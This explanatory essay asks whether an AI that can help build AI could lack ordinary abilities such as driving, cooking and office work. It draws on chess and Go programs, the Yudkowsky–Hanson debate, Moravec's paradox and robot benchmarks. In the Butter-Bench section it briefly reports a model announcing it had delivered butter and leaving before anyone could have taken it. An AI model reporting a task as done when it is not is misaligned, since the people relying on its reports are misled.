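# Whether an AI that can help build AI could lack ordinary abilities such as driving, cooking and office work

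## The claim, and four questions it runs together

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems by choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Now the leading AI companies hand parts of the work to their existing AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes those systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline. Some observers take this as a sign that AI will one day do the whole job. It remains uncertain how far the handover will go and what it will lead to, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) stresses.

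People often claim that an AI able to give substantial help in building AI would not plausibly lack the everyday competence of an ordinary adult. If it can help design a learning machine, they reason, it can surely drive to the shops, cook a dinner and do a day's work in an office, or could learn to. This inference is reasonable for people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who also led self-driving work at Tesla, has remarked that much of a person's knowledge and problem-solving ability is highly correlated and improves together from birth to adulthood. He meant this as a contrast with AI, as Metz (2026) reports in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. People who reject the claim think the inference fails for machines, and they point to a long record of programs that excelled at one hard task and failed at common ones.

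The dispute matters because it affects how much warning governments and the public would get. If the claim is right, AI that speeds up AI research will arrive together with AI that can do most ordinary work, and people will notice the change in their own workplaces. If it is wrong, a handful of companies could have AI that speeds up their research well before much changes anywhere else, and there would be far less warning. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* defends something close to the claim, arguing that AI able to do a researcher's entire job could already do most other jobs. By contrast, the forum post *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI R&D and has little reason yet to automate anything else, except to raise capital or earn money.

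### An argument about coders

Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where people often debate the future of AI, disagreed about this in 2025. One doubted that AI would speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI as broadly capable as a person. Because AGI does not exist yet, something less than AGI would have to do the research that leads to it, and the commenter suspected that automating this research was already "an AGI-level problem". The commenter also thought that large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, might be hardly more general than earlier game-playing programs.

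The other commenter replied that you can't have it both ways. A superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than any person, would be "relatively narrow AI" but would still accelerate AI progress. A superhuman AI researcher would be more general, though not fully general. Language models already covered more than AI research, since they could competently discuss philosophy, economics, art and history.

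The first commenter was not persuaded, arguing that generality is the ability to learn new skills and that having many skills isn't enough. A person can learn the basics of a video game released today within minutes. Game programs had needed many human examples to copy, then an enormous amount of practice at tasks a computer could grade. The commenter said AI research offers neither.

They never settled the question, partly because they meant different things by "general". One meant how much a system can do, and the other meant how fast it can learn. They also had different kinds of help in mind.

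### Two meanings of "help"

An AI can help build AI by speeding up part of the work or by replacing the people who do it. A tool could do the first without coming close to the second. If researchers spend half of every week writing code, a tool that did all the coding instantly could double their output. Without the researchers, though, the tool would produce no research, because nobody would be left to choose a question or decide whether a result is real.

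In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra sets out a scale for how fully machines can replace people. She imagines removing all the people from a line of work and asks how far output would fall. In every major sector so far, it would fall to nothing. Farming would stop without farmers, even though they would probably get well under a tenth of their present yields without their machines. Cotra's first milestone, *adequacy*, is the point at which machines can barely keep producing something on their own. At *parity*, losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing all the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this point, since a computer plays worse with a human partner. Cotra sets the bar for fully automated AI R&D somewhat beyond parity, where the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its rate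 of progress would drop by less than 25%, a figure she calls pretty arbitrary.

"Substantial help" could describe any point on this scale, and a good deal below it. A tool that only makes researchers' code run faster might be very useful, but few people would conclude that it can also cook. A system that carries on a company's research after all the researchers have left has to do everything they did at work, including the dull parts. The claim is therefore much bolder when it is made about the tool than about the system that replaces the researchers.

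### Narrow, general and jagged

A narrow system, such as a chess program, performs well on one kind of task and cannot do others unless somebody rebuilds or retrains it. Language models do not fit this description well. The Interconnects newsletter essay *State of play of AI progress* describes current AI as broad because it is getting better at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at a few.

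General competence is the ability to do, or quickly learn, the range of tasks an ordinary adult manages. The definition includes quick learning because no adult can do every job that adults do, but most can become passable at a new one before long. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, puts nearly all the emphasis on learning, and argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly and efficiently, and that a large stock of slowly acquired skills can't substitute for this. By that standard, a system could have absorbed every cookbook and driving manual in print and still lack general intelligence.

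An AI's abilities are jagged when it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for this in 2023, as he recalls in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing). People's abilities are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with a whole population and proposes an index of how far the model's profile departs from the human one. By this measure, a model with the same relative strengths and weaknesses as people is smooth, even if it is worse than people at everything.

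Narrowness and jaggedness would challenge the claim in different ways. A narrow AI would do AI research and nothing else, while a jagged one might do many things, including most of an office job, but fail at something a teenager can do. In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who also worked on the workshop report, suggests that this unevenness may last. She adds that AI could still end up better than people at most or all things, even if the unevenness lasts for years.

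### The four questions

People who argue about the claim tend to mix up four questions, and they often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

The question of *requirement* is whether building AI calls on ordinary abilities as parts of the work. Someone who runs experiments also has to read colleagues' messages, keep a plan going for weeks and notice when an instruction no longer applies. If research needs these abilities, an AI that takes over the research must have them, and with them a good part of an office worker's competence. Frying an egg is harder to see as part of the work, so the answer may well differ from one everyday task to another. It also depends on the kind of help, because a coding tool can leave the messages and the planning to somebody else.

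The question of *common cause* is whether the training that gives one ability also gives the other. Two abilities can go together without either being part of the other. Children who can do long division can usually spell, because school taught them both. Language models learn from an enormous range of text, so one might expect something similar of them. But developers also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check easily, and Toner gives this as the reason maths and code have moved so fast. Her contrasting example is planning a child's summer, where the camps vary in length, only some are accredited, and the child's friends are going to a few of them. This isn't intellectually taxing, but it's hard to say what a computer should score.

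The question of *coexistence* is whether any actual system has one ability without the other. A single clear case would show that this *can* happen. But the claim is only that it would not plausibly happen in an AI that helps build AI, so a case counts for more the more closely it resembles such an AI. A language model that programs superbly and cannot learn to drive would be stronger evidence than a chess program that cannot drive. The date of the case also matters, because a system may lack an ability either because the ability is out of its reach or because nobody has yet tried very hard to give it one.

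The question of *reach* is whether an AI that can help build AI could soon acquire the ordinary abilities it lacks. Toner says she often meets the argument that AI will be bad at some things only until it can automate AI R&D, because it can then do the research that makes it good at them. She is less confident of this, though she allows that it may turn out to be right. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects something similar. She thinks the systems produced by automated research would probably learn new skills, including operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need.

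*AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short forum post, describes a change of mind. Its author used to think that AI development would obviously be the last job to be automated, since an AI that could do it could then automate all the others. The author later thought it might be the first, because current methods need a lot of data, and data about other jobs may take a long time to collect, even for an AI. People in those jobs may also stall because they fear handing over their skills.

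If the answer on reach is yes, a weaker version of the claim holds. The AI researcher may be unable to drive at first, but it will soon be able to. How much this weaker claim matters depends almost entirely on how long "soon" is.

The four questions can have different answers. AI research might not require driving, even if the training that produces a good AI researcher also produces a good driver. Or a system might need a lot of ordinary competence to take over AI research, while many systems speed it up without any. Both claims in the forum exchange could be true, because they address different questions. The commenter who called automated research an AGI-level problem was talking about what the research requires, and the reply that language models can already discuss philosophy and history was about which abilities existing systems have.

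### Lacking a body and lacking the competence

A language model in a data centre cannot drive because it has no body. If this were all that people meant by lacking an ordinary ability, the claim that an AI able to help build AI must also have ordinary abilities would be false from the start. But someone can know how to drive and be physically unable to, like a driver who has broken both arms.

One way to avoid the problem is to count only "cognitive" tasks, which people sometimes take to mean anything a person could do remotely. Toner objects that this excludes a huge part of what people do, and that the line between cognitive and physical tasks is blurry. Her husband, a chemist, once worked in a German laboratory with a senior scientist who had perhaps 40 or 50 years of experience. Giving him advice would count as a cognitive task, because the scientist could have done it over a video call.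 Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI doing this well without having done any hands-on tinkering.

A fairer test is whether the system could manage all the tasks, including the physical ones, if it had the controls and as much practice as a human learner gets. The controls, which stand in for the missing body, might be a link to the steering and pedals, a pair of robot arms with cameras, or just a mouse and keyboard. The limit on practice matters just as much, because a system that needs a million hours at the wheel lacks an ordinary adult's competence, however well it drives afterwards. Managing a task means doing it about as well as an ordinary adult, day after day, without somebody standing by to take over.

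A system can fail this test because it lacks knowledge, plans poorly or has poor control. A learner driver, for example, needs to know the rules of the road and the meaning of the signs, most of which a written exam can cover. Planning includes getting into the correct lane early, or slowing down when a ball rolls out from between two parked cars because a child may follow it. Control means holding the car steady and braking smoothly, with constant corrections and no time to stop and think. An AI could score full marks on the written exam and still drive dangerously because its planning or control is poor.

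Most of the knowledge a home cook needs is in books. Planning means getting the rice and the fish ready at the same time, and working out what to do if there are no eggs. Control means chopping an onion, or turning the fish without breaking it, in a kitchen where the knives aren't where the cook expects them. A human beginner gets this wrong for a few weeks. An AI that dictates a perfect recipe has shown the knowledge and perhaps some of the planning.

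An office clerk's job involves little physical skill, and control means reading a screen and clicking the right button. Most of the difficulty lies in knowledge that nobody has written down properly, and in keeping track of a request over several days. Toner describes a colleague who manages a research centre's finances through awkward university portals. Some of the guidance documents are out of date, and the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or call. A new clerk learns much of this by asking around. Under the test, an AI would get the same few weeks to learn and the same people to ask.

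## Chess and Go: programs that mastered one task

### A prediction about chess

For most of the twentieth century, chess seemed a good place to look for general intelligence in a machine. Strong players plan, weigh risks and learn from their losses, and most people who watch a grandmaster assume the player is highly intelligent. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, argued in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page records his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years, though it took forty.

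Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote that there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, but "they will not be exclusively chess players". They would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

Hofstadter called this a speculation and warned that his opinions might change. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", or look at a task from outside it. He thought a program with that ability would not stay limited to chess for long, and that no program could beat everyone at chess without it. Applied to AI research instead of chess, his argument is nearly the claim that an AI able to help build AI would not lack ordinary abilities.

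### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. Deep Blue could only play chess. It won by searching very quickly through possible moves and scoring positions with a formula that its designers had tuned by hand.

This kind of search lists every legal move, then every reply to each move, and so on until time runs out. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves for each side produces about 1.5 million positions. The program scores the position at the end of each line. It then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose the best move for itself, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

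A shortcut called alpha-beta avoids much of this work. Suppose the program has already found a safe move and is now checking a knight move. If it finds one reply that wins the program's queen, it can reject the knight move without checking the other 34. Newell and Simon came up with this shortcut, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki, three other people invented it independently.

Deep Blue ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 16 specially designed chess chips in each node. It examined about 200 million positions per second on average, or about 36 billion in three minutes.

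Few of those positions were checkmates, so the machine also needed a way to judge who was ahead in an unfinished game. Its designers tried to build every consideration they could find in chess books into the chips. They also added terms for the known weaknesses of chess computers, and left a way to attach extra hardware in case opponents found new weaknesses. People ultimately decided how much a safe king was worth compared with an extra pawn.

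Hardly any of this was useful outside chess. The chips could only generate chess moves and score chess positions. Alpha-beta search also works for draughts and many other two-player games, but someone has to supply a new list of moves and a new scoring formula for each game. Tasks outside games often have neither. Driving, for example, doesn't involve taking turns with a single opponent and choosing from about 35 moves, as chess does.

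Even within chess, Deep Blue had very little knowledge that it could use for anything except choosing a move. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out that it could not answer questions like "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, though a child who has played for a week can do both. Davis was writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, but Deep Blue did not need to learn to answer such questions to beat him a year later.

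In February 1996, while Deep Blue was still losing to Kasparov, Hofstadter told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. At a meeting at Google in 2014, he admitted that his prediction about chess had been "dead wrong".

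### The inference that failed

A person learns chess with the same brain that learned to read, cross the road and hold a conversation, so anyone who meets a grandmaster can safely assume all of those abilities. Deep Blue reached the same level of play by a method that required none of them. It was therefore a mistake to reason that a machine that plays chess superbly must be generally able, as people who play superbly are.

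We often infer from a person's skill at one hard task that they have other abilities. Someone who can multiply eight-digit numbers in their head, for example, is probably quick at other things. Without noticing, we drop this inference for simpler machines such as pocket calculators.

Arguing that an AI that can do AI research must be able to cook because human researchers can cook therefore repeats the mistake of assuming that a chess program must have the other abilities of human chess players. Deep Blue refutes only this argument. An AI that can do research may still have to possess ordinary abilities such as cooking, either because research requires them or because whatever produces the ability to do research also produces them.

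### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Programs took almost two decades longer to master Go than chess. John McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, remarked that chess programs rely on the game's limited branching, which keeps the number of possibilities worth examining manageable. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. Worse, nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring an unfinished game.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, got around this by training neural networks to judge positions. The AlphaGo program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 used one network to suggest good moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it was first trained on games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, used a single network and learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

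1. The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability *p* for every possible move. The other is a number *v* that estimates the final result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At the start, both are little better than noise.
2. Before each move, the program searches 1,600 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far in the search, with a bonus for moves it has hardly tried. Whenever a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move that led there.
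3. The program counts how often the search went down each of the moves available now. These shares, called *π*, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because they come from looking ahead. It chooses its move according to them.
4. Both sides play like this until the game ends. The rules then settle who won, which gives the result *z*, either +1 or −1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that, for positions from recent games, *v* comes closer to *z* and *p* comes closer to *π*. The improved network then plays more games.

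Training minimises (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*, plus a small term, omitted here, that stops the network's internal numbers from growing too large. The first part penalises the difference between the network's prediction of who will win, *v*, and the actual result, *z*. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities, *p*, match those from the search, *π*. Suppose the network gives a move a 5% chance, but the search devotes 40% of its effort to that move because it keeps turning out well. Training then pushes the 5% towards 40%. Next time the network will suggest the move straight away, and the search can start from there and look further.

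The result was striking because no human teacher took part in this loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program reached a superhuman level after three days and became the strongest version of AlphaGo up to then, with nothing about Go handcrafted into its network. People still gave it the rules, chose the type of network and designed the search.

AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days, but it played about 4.9 million games in that time. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. In a test that allowed a machine only as much practice as a human learner gets, AlphaGo Zero would still have been a beginner at the end.

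### One method and many single-game players

The name AlphaGo Zero can refer to a trained program or to the method that produced it, and the method is much more general. The program is as narrow as Deep Blue. Its network has one output for each of the 361 points on a Go board and one for passing, so it cannot output a chess move.

The method transfers between games much better than the trained networks do. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which followed within months, used essentially the same procedure for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). Starting from the rules alone, it reached a superhuman level in each within a day. MuZero, in 2019, did not need the rules for its search because it learned to predict the consequences of its moves well enough to plan with them. It mastered the same three board games and dozens of Atari video games. In both cases, though, DeepMind trained a new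 network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

An engineer who applies AlphaZero to a second game starts again with an empty network, whereas a person who learns a second game keeps the first and often learns the second faster because of it. One reader in the online argument about AlphaGo Zero described a learning tool that people can use on many tasks, "but only one task at a time".

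The method also has requirements that everyday life rarely meets. To look ahead, the system needs rules that it knows or can learn. Go is ideal because a computer can reproduce it perfectly. Another reader suggested that a system of the same type might work out nuclear physics from the laws governing subatomic particles, then chemistry from nuclear physics, and perhaps biochemistry with some human help. Somebody replied that Go is easy to simulate, whereas physicists struggle to simulate even a simple quantum system like an atom.

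The method also needs a clear score, which the rules of Go provide at the end of every game. It also needs a huge amount of practice, which is only possible when failed attempts have no real consequences. A program can lose a million games of Go and start the next with an empty board, but every burnt dinner wastes food and someone's time. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by building a simulator, but the system then learns the simulator's mistakes too.

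A very general method can still yield only narrow products. Eric Drexler, a researcher who has written about the future of AI, imagined something like this for the whole field, with AI arriving as a collection of services. Automated AI research would keep producing better general building blocks, and other services would use them to do particular jobs. A surgical system built this way would need little knowledge outside surgery. In this picture, an AI could be very good at AI research without being able to drive, although another system built with its help might drive very well.

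### What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about

AlphaGo Zero revived what Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson called the "foom" debate. They had been arguing since 2008 about whether a single AI system might improve so quickly that its abilities overtook those of the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, while Hanson thought that AI would improve through the accumulated work of many firms, each contributing specialised knowledge and components, and that no project would get very far ahead.

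Yudkowsky thought Go was evidence against Hanson's view. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, including standard opening sequences and a tradition of teaching children from an early age, and AlphaGo Zero improved by discarding all of it. AlphaGo Zero also didn't depend on components from many other companies. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human player, without an AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

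Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo obviously lacks something that makes people more general than it is. But he argued that if progress had to be slow and specific to each field even with that ingredient, it should also have looked slow and piecemeal before anyone found it, and in Go it hadn't. He expected critics to reply that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. Those critics would then have to hold that the rest of the world contains vital facts that even a very fast mind could learn only slowly. He wanted people to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

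Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. None of these tools had brought anyone close to a machine with general ability. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and expected more. But most useful software combines many simple tools, and the hard part is usually managing the complexity of the combination. He thought that finding another tool was little evidence of whether a few tools would eventually be enough.

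He set a high standard for "general". In another post on Go programs, he described human-level AI as software that is competent at almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. That range is closer to the abilities of a whole nation than to those of one firm. A Go program has about the scope of an ordinary software product, and small teams sometimes make big leaps with a single product. Nations improve much more steadily because they combine many separate activities. He asked anyone who thought AI was different to collect data on many software projects and show that AI innovations were larger and more general than the rest.

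A reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than just another tool, since it had replaced complicated, specialised parts with a simpler design and played better as a result. If this kept happening, complexity might not be the obstacle Hanson thought it was. Hanson answered that one spectacular program doesn't establish a trend. He compared it to a big terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, though each quiet day is slight evidence that they aren't, and the whole record may show no change. That seems right to me about a single program, but it also means that a long series of such programs should change one's mind.

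Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said two kinds of evidence would support Yudkowsky's view. One was a long-run data series in which AI systems become steadily more capable without becoming more complex. The other was strong scientific agreement that the human brain is simple and uniform. Hanson accepted both as reasonable tests.

Later language models partly support both sides. A fairly uniform kind of network, trained mostly on text, can now write programs, translate and discuss economics, which fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than a world where every occupation needs its own components. But these models got much of their ability from an immense record of human writing. Hanson had always said that power came from this kind of accumulated knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

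The two men's views lead to different expectations about whether an AI that can do AI research could lack ordinary abilities, though neither was addressing that question. If broad competence takes a huge number of separate pieces, an AI might well have the pieces for AI research and lack those for running an office. If a few general methods are enough, such gaps should be fewer and close sooner.

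### Would a chemist come with an engineer?

The part of the argument closest to the claim is in the comments on Hanson's reply. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, pointed out there that people never evolved separate mental machinery for physics, chemistry or computer science. These abilities "naturally fell out" of others that our ancestors needed. He therefore expected machines with general reasoning to gain such abilities together. He was confident that nobody would work out how to make an AI as good as people at chemistry without also making one as good as people at mechanical engineering at about the same time.

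The evolutionary premise is hard to dispute, since our ancestors did not balance chemical equations and a few thousand years is too short to evolve an organ for it. But the premise covers only abilities that are recent in evolutionary terms. Seeing, grasping and keeping one's balance have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. Even if Bensinger is right about scientists, a machine with the reasoning of a chemist could still lack the control that a cook needs to turn a fish in a pan. Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

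The inference from people to machines is weaker, because the same reasoning seems to apply to chess. People didn't evolve a specific ability to play chess either. They rely on more general abilities, yet Deep Blue played better than any person and could do nothing else. A machine may be able to do a task without the general abilities that people use for it.

Bensinger could reply that he was talking about reasoning in the real world where, unlike in chess, a system must deal with things too complicated to simulate in full. Narrow programs can do parts of a chemist's job, but doing the whole job may in practice require something like a person's general reasoning. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but cannot decide which protein is worth studying. In a later discussion, someone defending much the same view allowed that a technique might produce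 an AI astrophysicist that wasn't also a biochemist, but expected it to be a weird technique that you would have to aim for on purpose.

One commenter agreed that people have no chemistry module but rejected Bensinger's conclusion, comparing the mind to a toolbox. A toolbox holds saws, drills and screwdrivers, each of which does one narrow thing but is useful for many jobs. With enough of them, you can build almost any piece of furniture without needing a special tool for wardrobes or chests of drawers. A mind might be general in the same way, with many specialised parts that together cover most problems. The commenter asked Bensinger why he believed in a single universal mechanism instead. This is a fair question because the lack of a separate chemistry module fits both explanations equally well.

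But the toolbox analogy doesn't show that abilities will arrive separately. If chemistry and engineering need nearly all the same tools, anyone equipped for one is almost equipped for the other, and Bensinger's prediction is right, though for a reason he didn't give. The analogy does allow for a gap caused by one missing tool. Someone with excellent saws but no drill can make some beautiful things but can't put up a shelf. Similarly, an AI might do most of a researcher's work and still fail at an ordinary task that needs something research hardly uses.

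Another reader observed that anyone with a PC can run one program for chess and another for share prices, and that an AI unable to do the same would hardly count as general. A program that sends each task to a suitable narrow program could therefore be much more general than any of its parts. This works well when the right program exists and the task is easy to recognise. If the task is unfamiliar or needs a program that nobody has made yet, the program doing the choosing has to work out much of the solution itself, and it's no longer obvious that it is narrow.

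### Why AI research is unlike chess

Some parts of AI research resemble a game. Engineers have long used programs that try out thousands of designs for a neural network, score each one on a fixed test and keep the best. The program's options are limited, the score is clear and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Such a program helps to build AI but can do nothing else. If this counted as "substantial help", it would already disprove the claim that an AI able to give such help would also have ordinary abilities.

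Unlike chess or Go, AI research as a whole has no list of legal moves and no agreed final score. A researcher can change the data, the network or the training method, or can decide that the project was a bad idea and start another. A new technique may do well on this month's tests and turn out a year later to be a dead end. Large experiments take weeks and a lot of money, so nobody can run millions of them, and small, cheap ones don't always predict what happens at full size.

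Building AI also takes many skills that chess doesn't require. Researchers read papers and judge which results to believe. They write and debug software, and they explain to colleagues why an expensive experiment is worth the money.

Hofstadter's idea about stepping outside the system may suit AI research better than it suited chess. Davis thought the idea profoundly right even though the prediction had failed, because a reasoner that can step back from a task can adapt in ways that others can't. He thought Kasparov won in 1996 this way, by working out where the machine was weak and steering the games there. Deep Blue's victory the next year showed that, in chess, enough search could make up for lacking this ability. AI research constantly requires stepping back. For example, a model's score may jump because the test answers have leaked into its training data. That is a success for a program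 that only maximises the score, but a competent researcher discards the result and looks for a better test.

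## Cooking and housework: language models and robots

Language models are a much better test of the claim than chess programs because they already help with AI research. They have also learned much of what people have written about cooking. It therefore matters whether one could cook if given a robot.

### What it takes to fry a fish

A current language model can supply a recipe and a sensible plan for a dinner of fried fish and rice. A robot needs little extra knowledge apart from facts about the particular kitchen, such as which ring on the hob heats slowly.

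The plan, though, consists of steps like "turn the fish", which a robot's motors can't execute directly. The robot has to break each step into arm movements and check that one step has worked before it starts the next.

Perception is more mixed. A model can usually identify the pan, the fish and the spatula in a photograph of the worktop. To pick up the spatula, a robot also has to determine which way the handle points and how far away it is, to within a centimetre or so. A model can identify every object correctly and still be unable to determine either.

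Written knowledge leaves out many of the physical details of grasping. A recipe may include the instruction to slide the spatula under the fish, but not the angle or the force, because readers can judge these by feel. A robot has to set both many times a second and change them when the fish starts to slip.

A robot also has to detect and correct its own mistakes. A language model can give good advice about a fish that has stuck to the pan if someone tells it about the problem, but a robot has to notice the problem before the fish tears and decide whether to wait or push harder.

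The model does well at the parts that people learn from books and advice. It can't do some things that most five-year-olds can, like judging where a spoon is and picking it up.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that formal reasoning is easier to build into machines than sight and movement. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

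Moravec argued that evolution has had longer to improve older skills, so they should be harder to reproduce. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation is partly right but incomplete. He points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, starts with how much information a brain holds. It has around 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can specify only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, not the strength of each connection. People acquire the rest during their lives.

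Erdil estimates that the largest AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and learn from far more data. He reasons that if people are still better at some tasks, their brains must have better methods for learning and doing them. Evolution would have produced such methods where it had a very long time to act and where doing the task better meant leaving more descendants. Seeing and handling objects meet both conditions. Mathematics is too recent to meet the first. Communication is old, but Erdil argues that being good at it gave little advantage when everyone else was bad at it.

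This would also explain why the old skills look easy. After such long selection, nearly everyone has these skills at close to the best level the design allows, and we tend to judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ at it. One mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another, but nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. Erdil believes that moving our muscles is harder than language and that language is harder than chess, but judging by how much people differ leads us to think the reverse.

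His account makes predictions. He expects AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of scientific research, including AI research, fairly early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. That would allow an AI to be very useful in AI research while it still couldn't fry a fish. (He thinks a researcher's whole job is much harder to automate than its abstract parts.)

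A critic can object that the paradox rests on a selective list of tasks. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as telling whether a light is on, and others are hard for both, such as predicting the weather two months ahead. Nobody brings these up, because they aren't surprising. If we drew tasks at random, we might find that what is hard for people is usually hard for machines too.

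That may be true, and Erdil rejects the claim that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. But his account can be right even if the paradox doesn't hold for most tasks, as long as the exceptions are where he predicts, among skills that are both ancient and valuable for survival. Housework involves many such skills. Because he states these conditions in advance, he can't simply pick the examples that suit him. His explanation is still speculative, as he says, and it assumes that better designs existed for evolution to find.

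In a different objection, a commenter on the essay suggested that walking and using our hands seem easy only because we can't remember learning them in the first few years of life. Another reader replied that nearly everyone becomes good at these things after an ordinary upbringing, while the same amount of training in chess would leave people with very different levels of skill. The best marathon runners take about two hours, and a healthy person could walk the distance in about nine. But that person would still lose to a chess champion if given four and a half times as long to think.

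The reply seems right about why these skills look easy, but the objection matters for any fair comparison with a robot. An adult who has never cooked has still had decades of practice handling objects, so a robot given only a beginner cook's few weeks of practice is at a big disadvantage.

### Passing the butter

Some researchers have tried to test a model's practical judgement without requiring difficult movements. Many household robots use a language model to decide what to do next and a second network to move the arms. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for the second network by using a small wheeled robot without arms, much like a robot vacuum cleaner, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real settings.

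The language model controlled the robot through simple commands, such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or sending a message. The robot had to deliver butter to someone in an office. The researchers split this into five smaller tasks, added the whole delivery as a sixth, and had each of six models try every task five times. Three people also did the tasks remotely with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

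| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, while people averaged 95%. In one run, Grok 4 sent a message that it had delivered the butter and went back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked the butter up. When models had to reach the kitchen in stages, they kept choosing points in a straight line towards it without accounting for the walls. The researchers attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on this task to luck, because failed attempts had made the robot drift round a corner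 and end up close enough.

The Andon Labs team wrote in an informal account, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, that their robot could solve maths problems nobody at the company could, but kept driving off the stairs when they asked it to clean the office.

With five attempts at each task, one lucky run adds 20 percentage points to a model's score on that task, so the ranking of the models means little. The waiting task may also have been badly designed, since people often failed it too. Chance and poor design are less likely to explain the results on the task in which the user had left their desk, where models failed all 30 attempts and people succeeded every time. Specialised training did not help much either. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned to reason about physical space, scored 27%.

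### Newer models in a simulated kitchen

The models in Butter-Bench date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, most of them newer, on a range of simulated robots and a real robot dog. The work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In one of their tests, which is close to cooking, a simulated robot arm fixed in place in a kitchen had to do jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. The language model received camera images and force-sensor readings, but not the locations of the objects, and replied with seven numbers that controlled how the robot's hand moved. Each model made 200 attempts. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of them, and several models never succeeded. Newer models got further before failing, and more often reached and grasped the right object.

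The researchers then tried several ways of helping the models see. Neither colouring the image by distance nor labelling the objects in it made much difference. A movable marker helped a lot, because the model could place it on any point in the image and be told what was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Without the marker, the model could recognise the plate but often couldn't locate it precisely.

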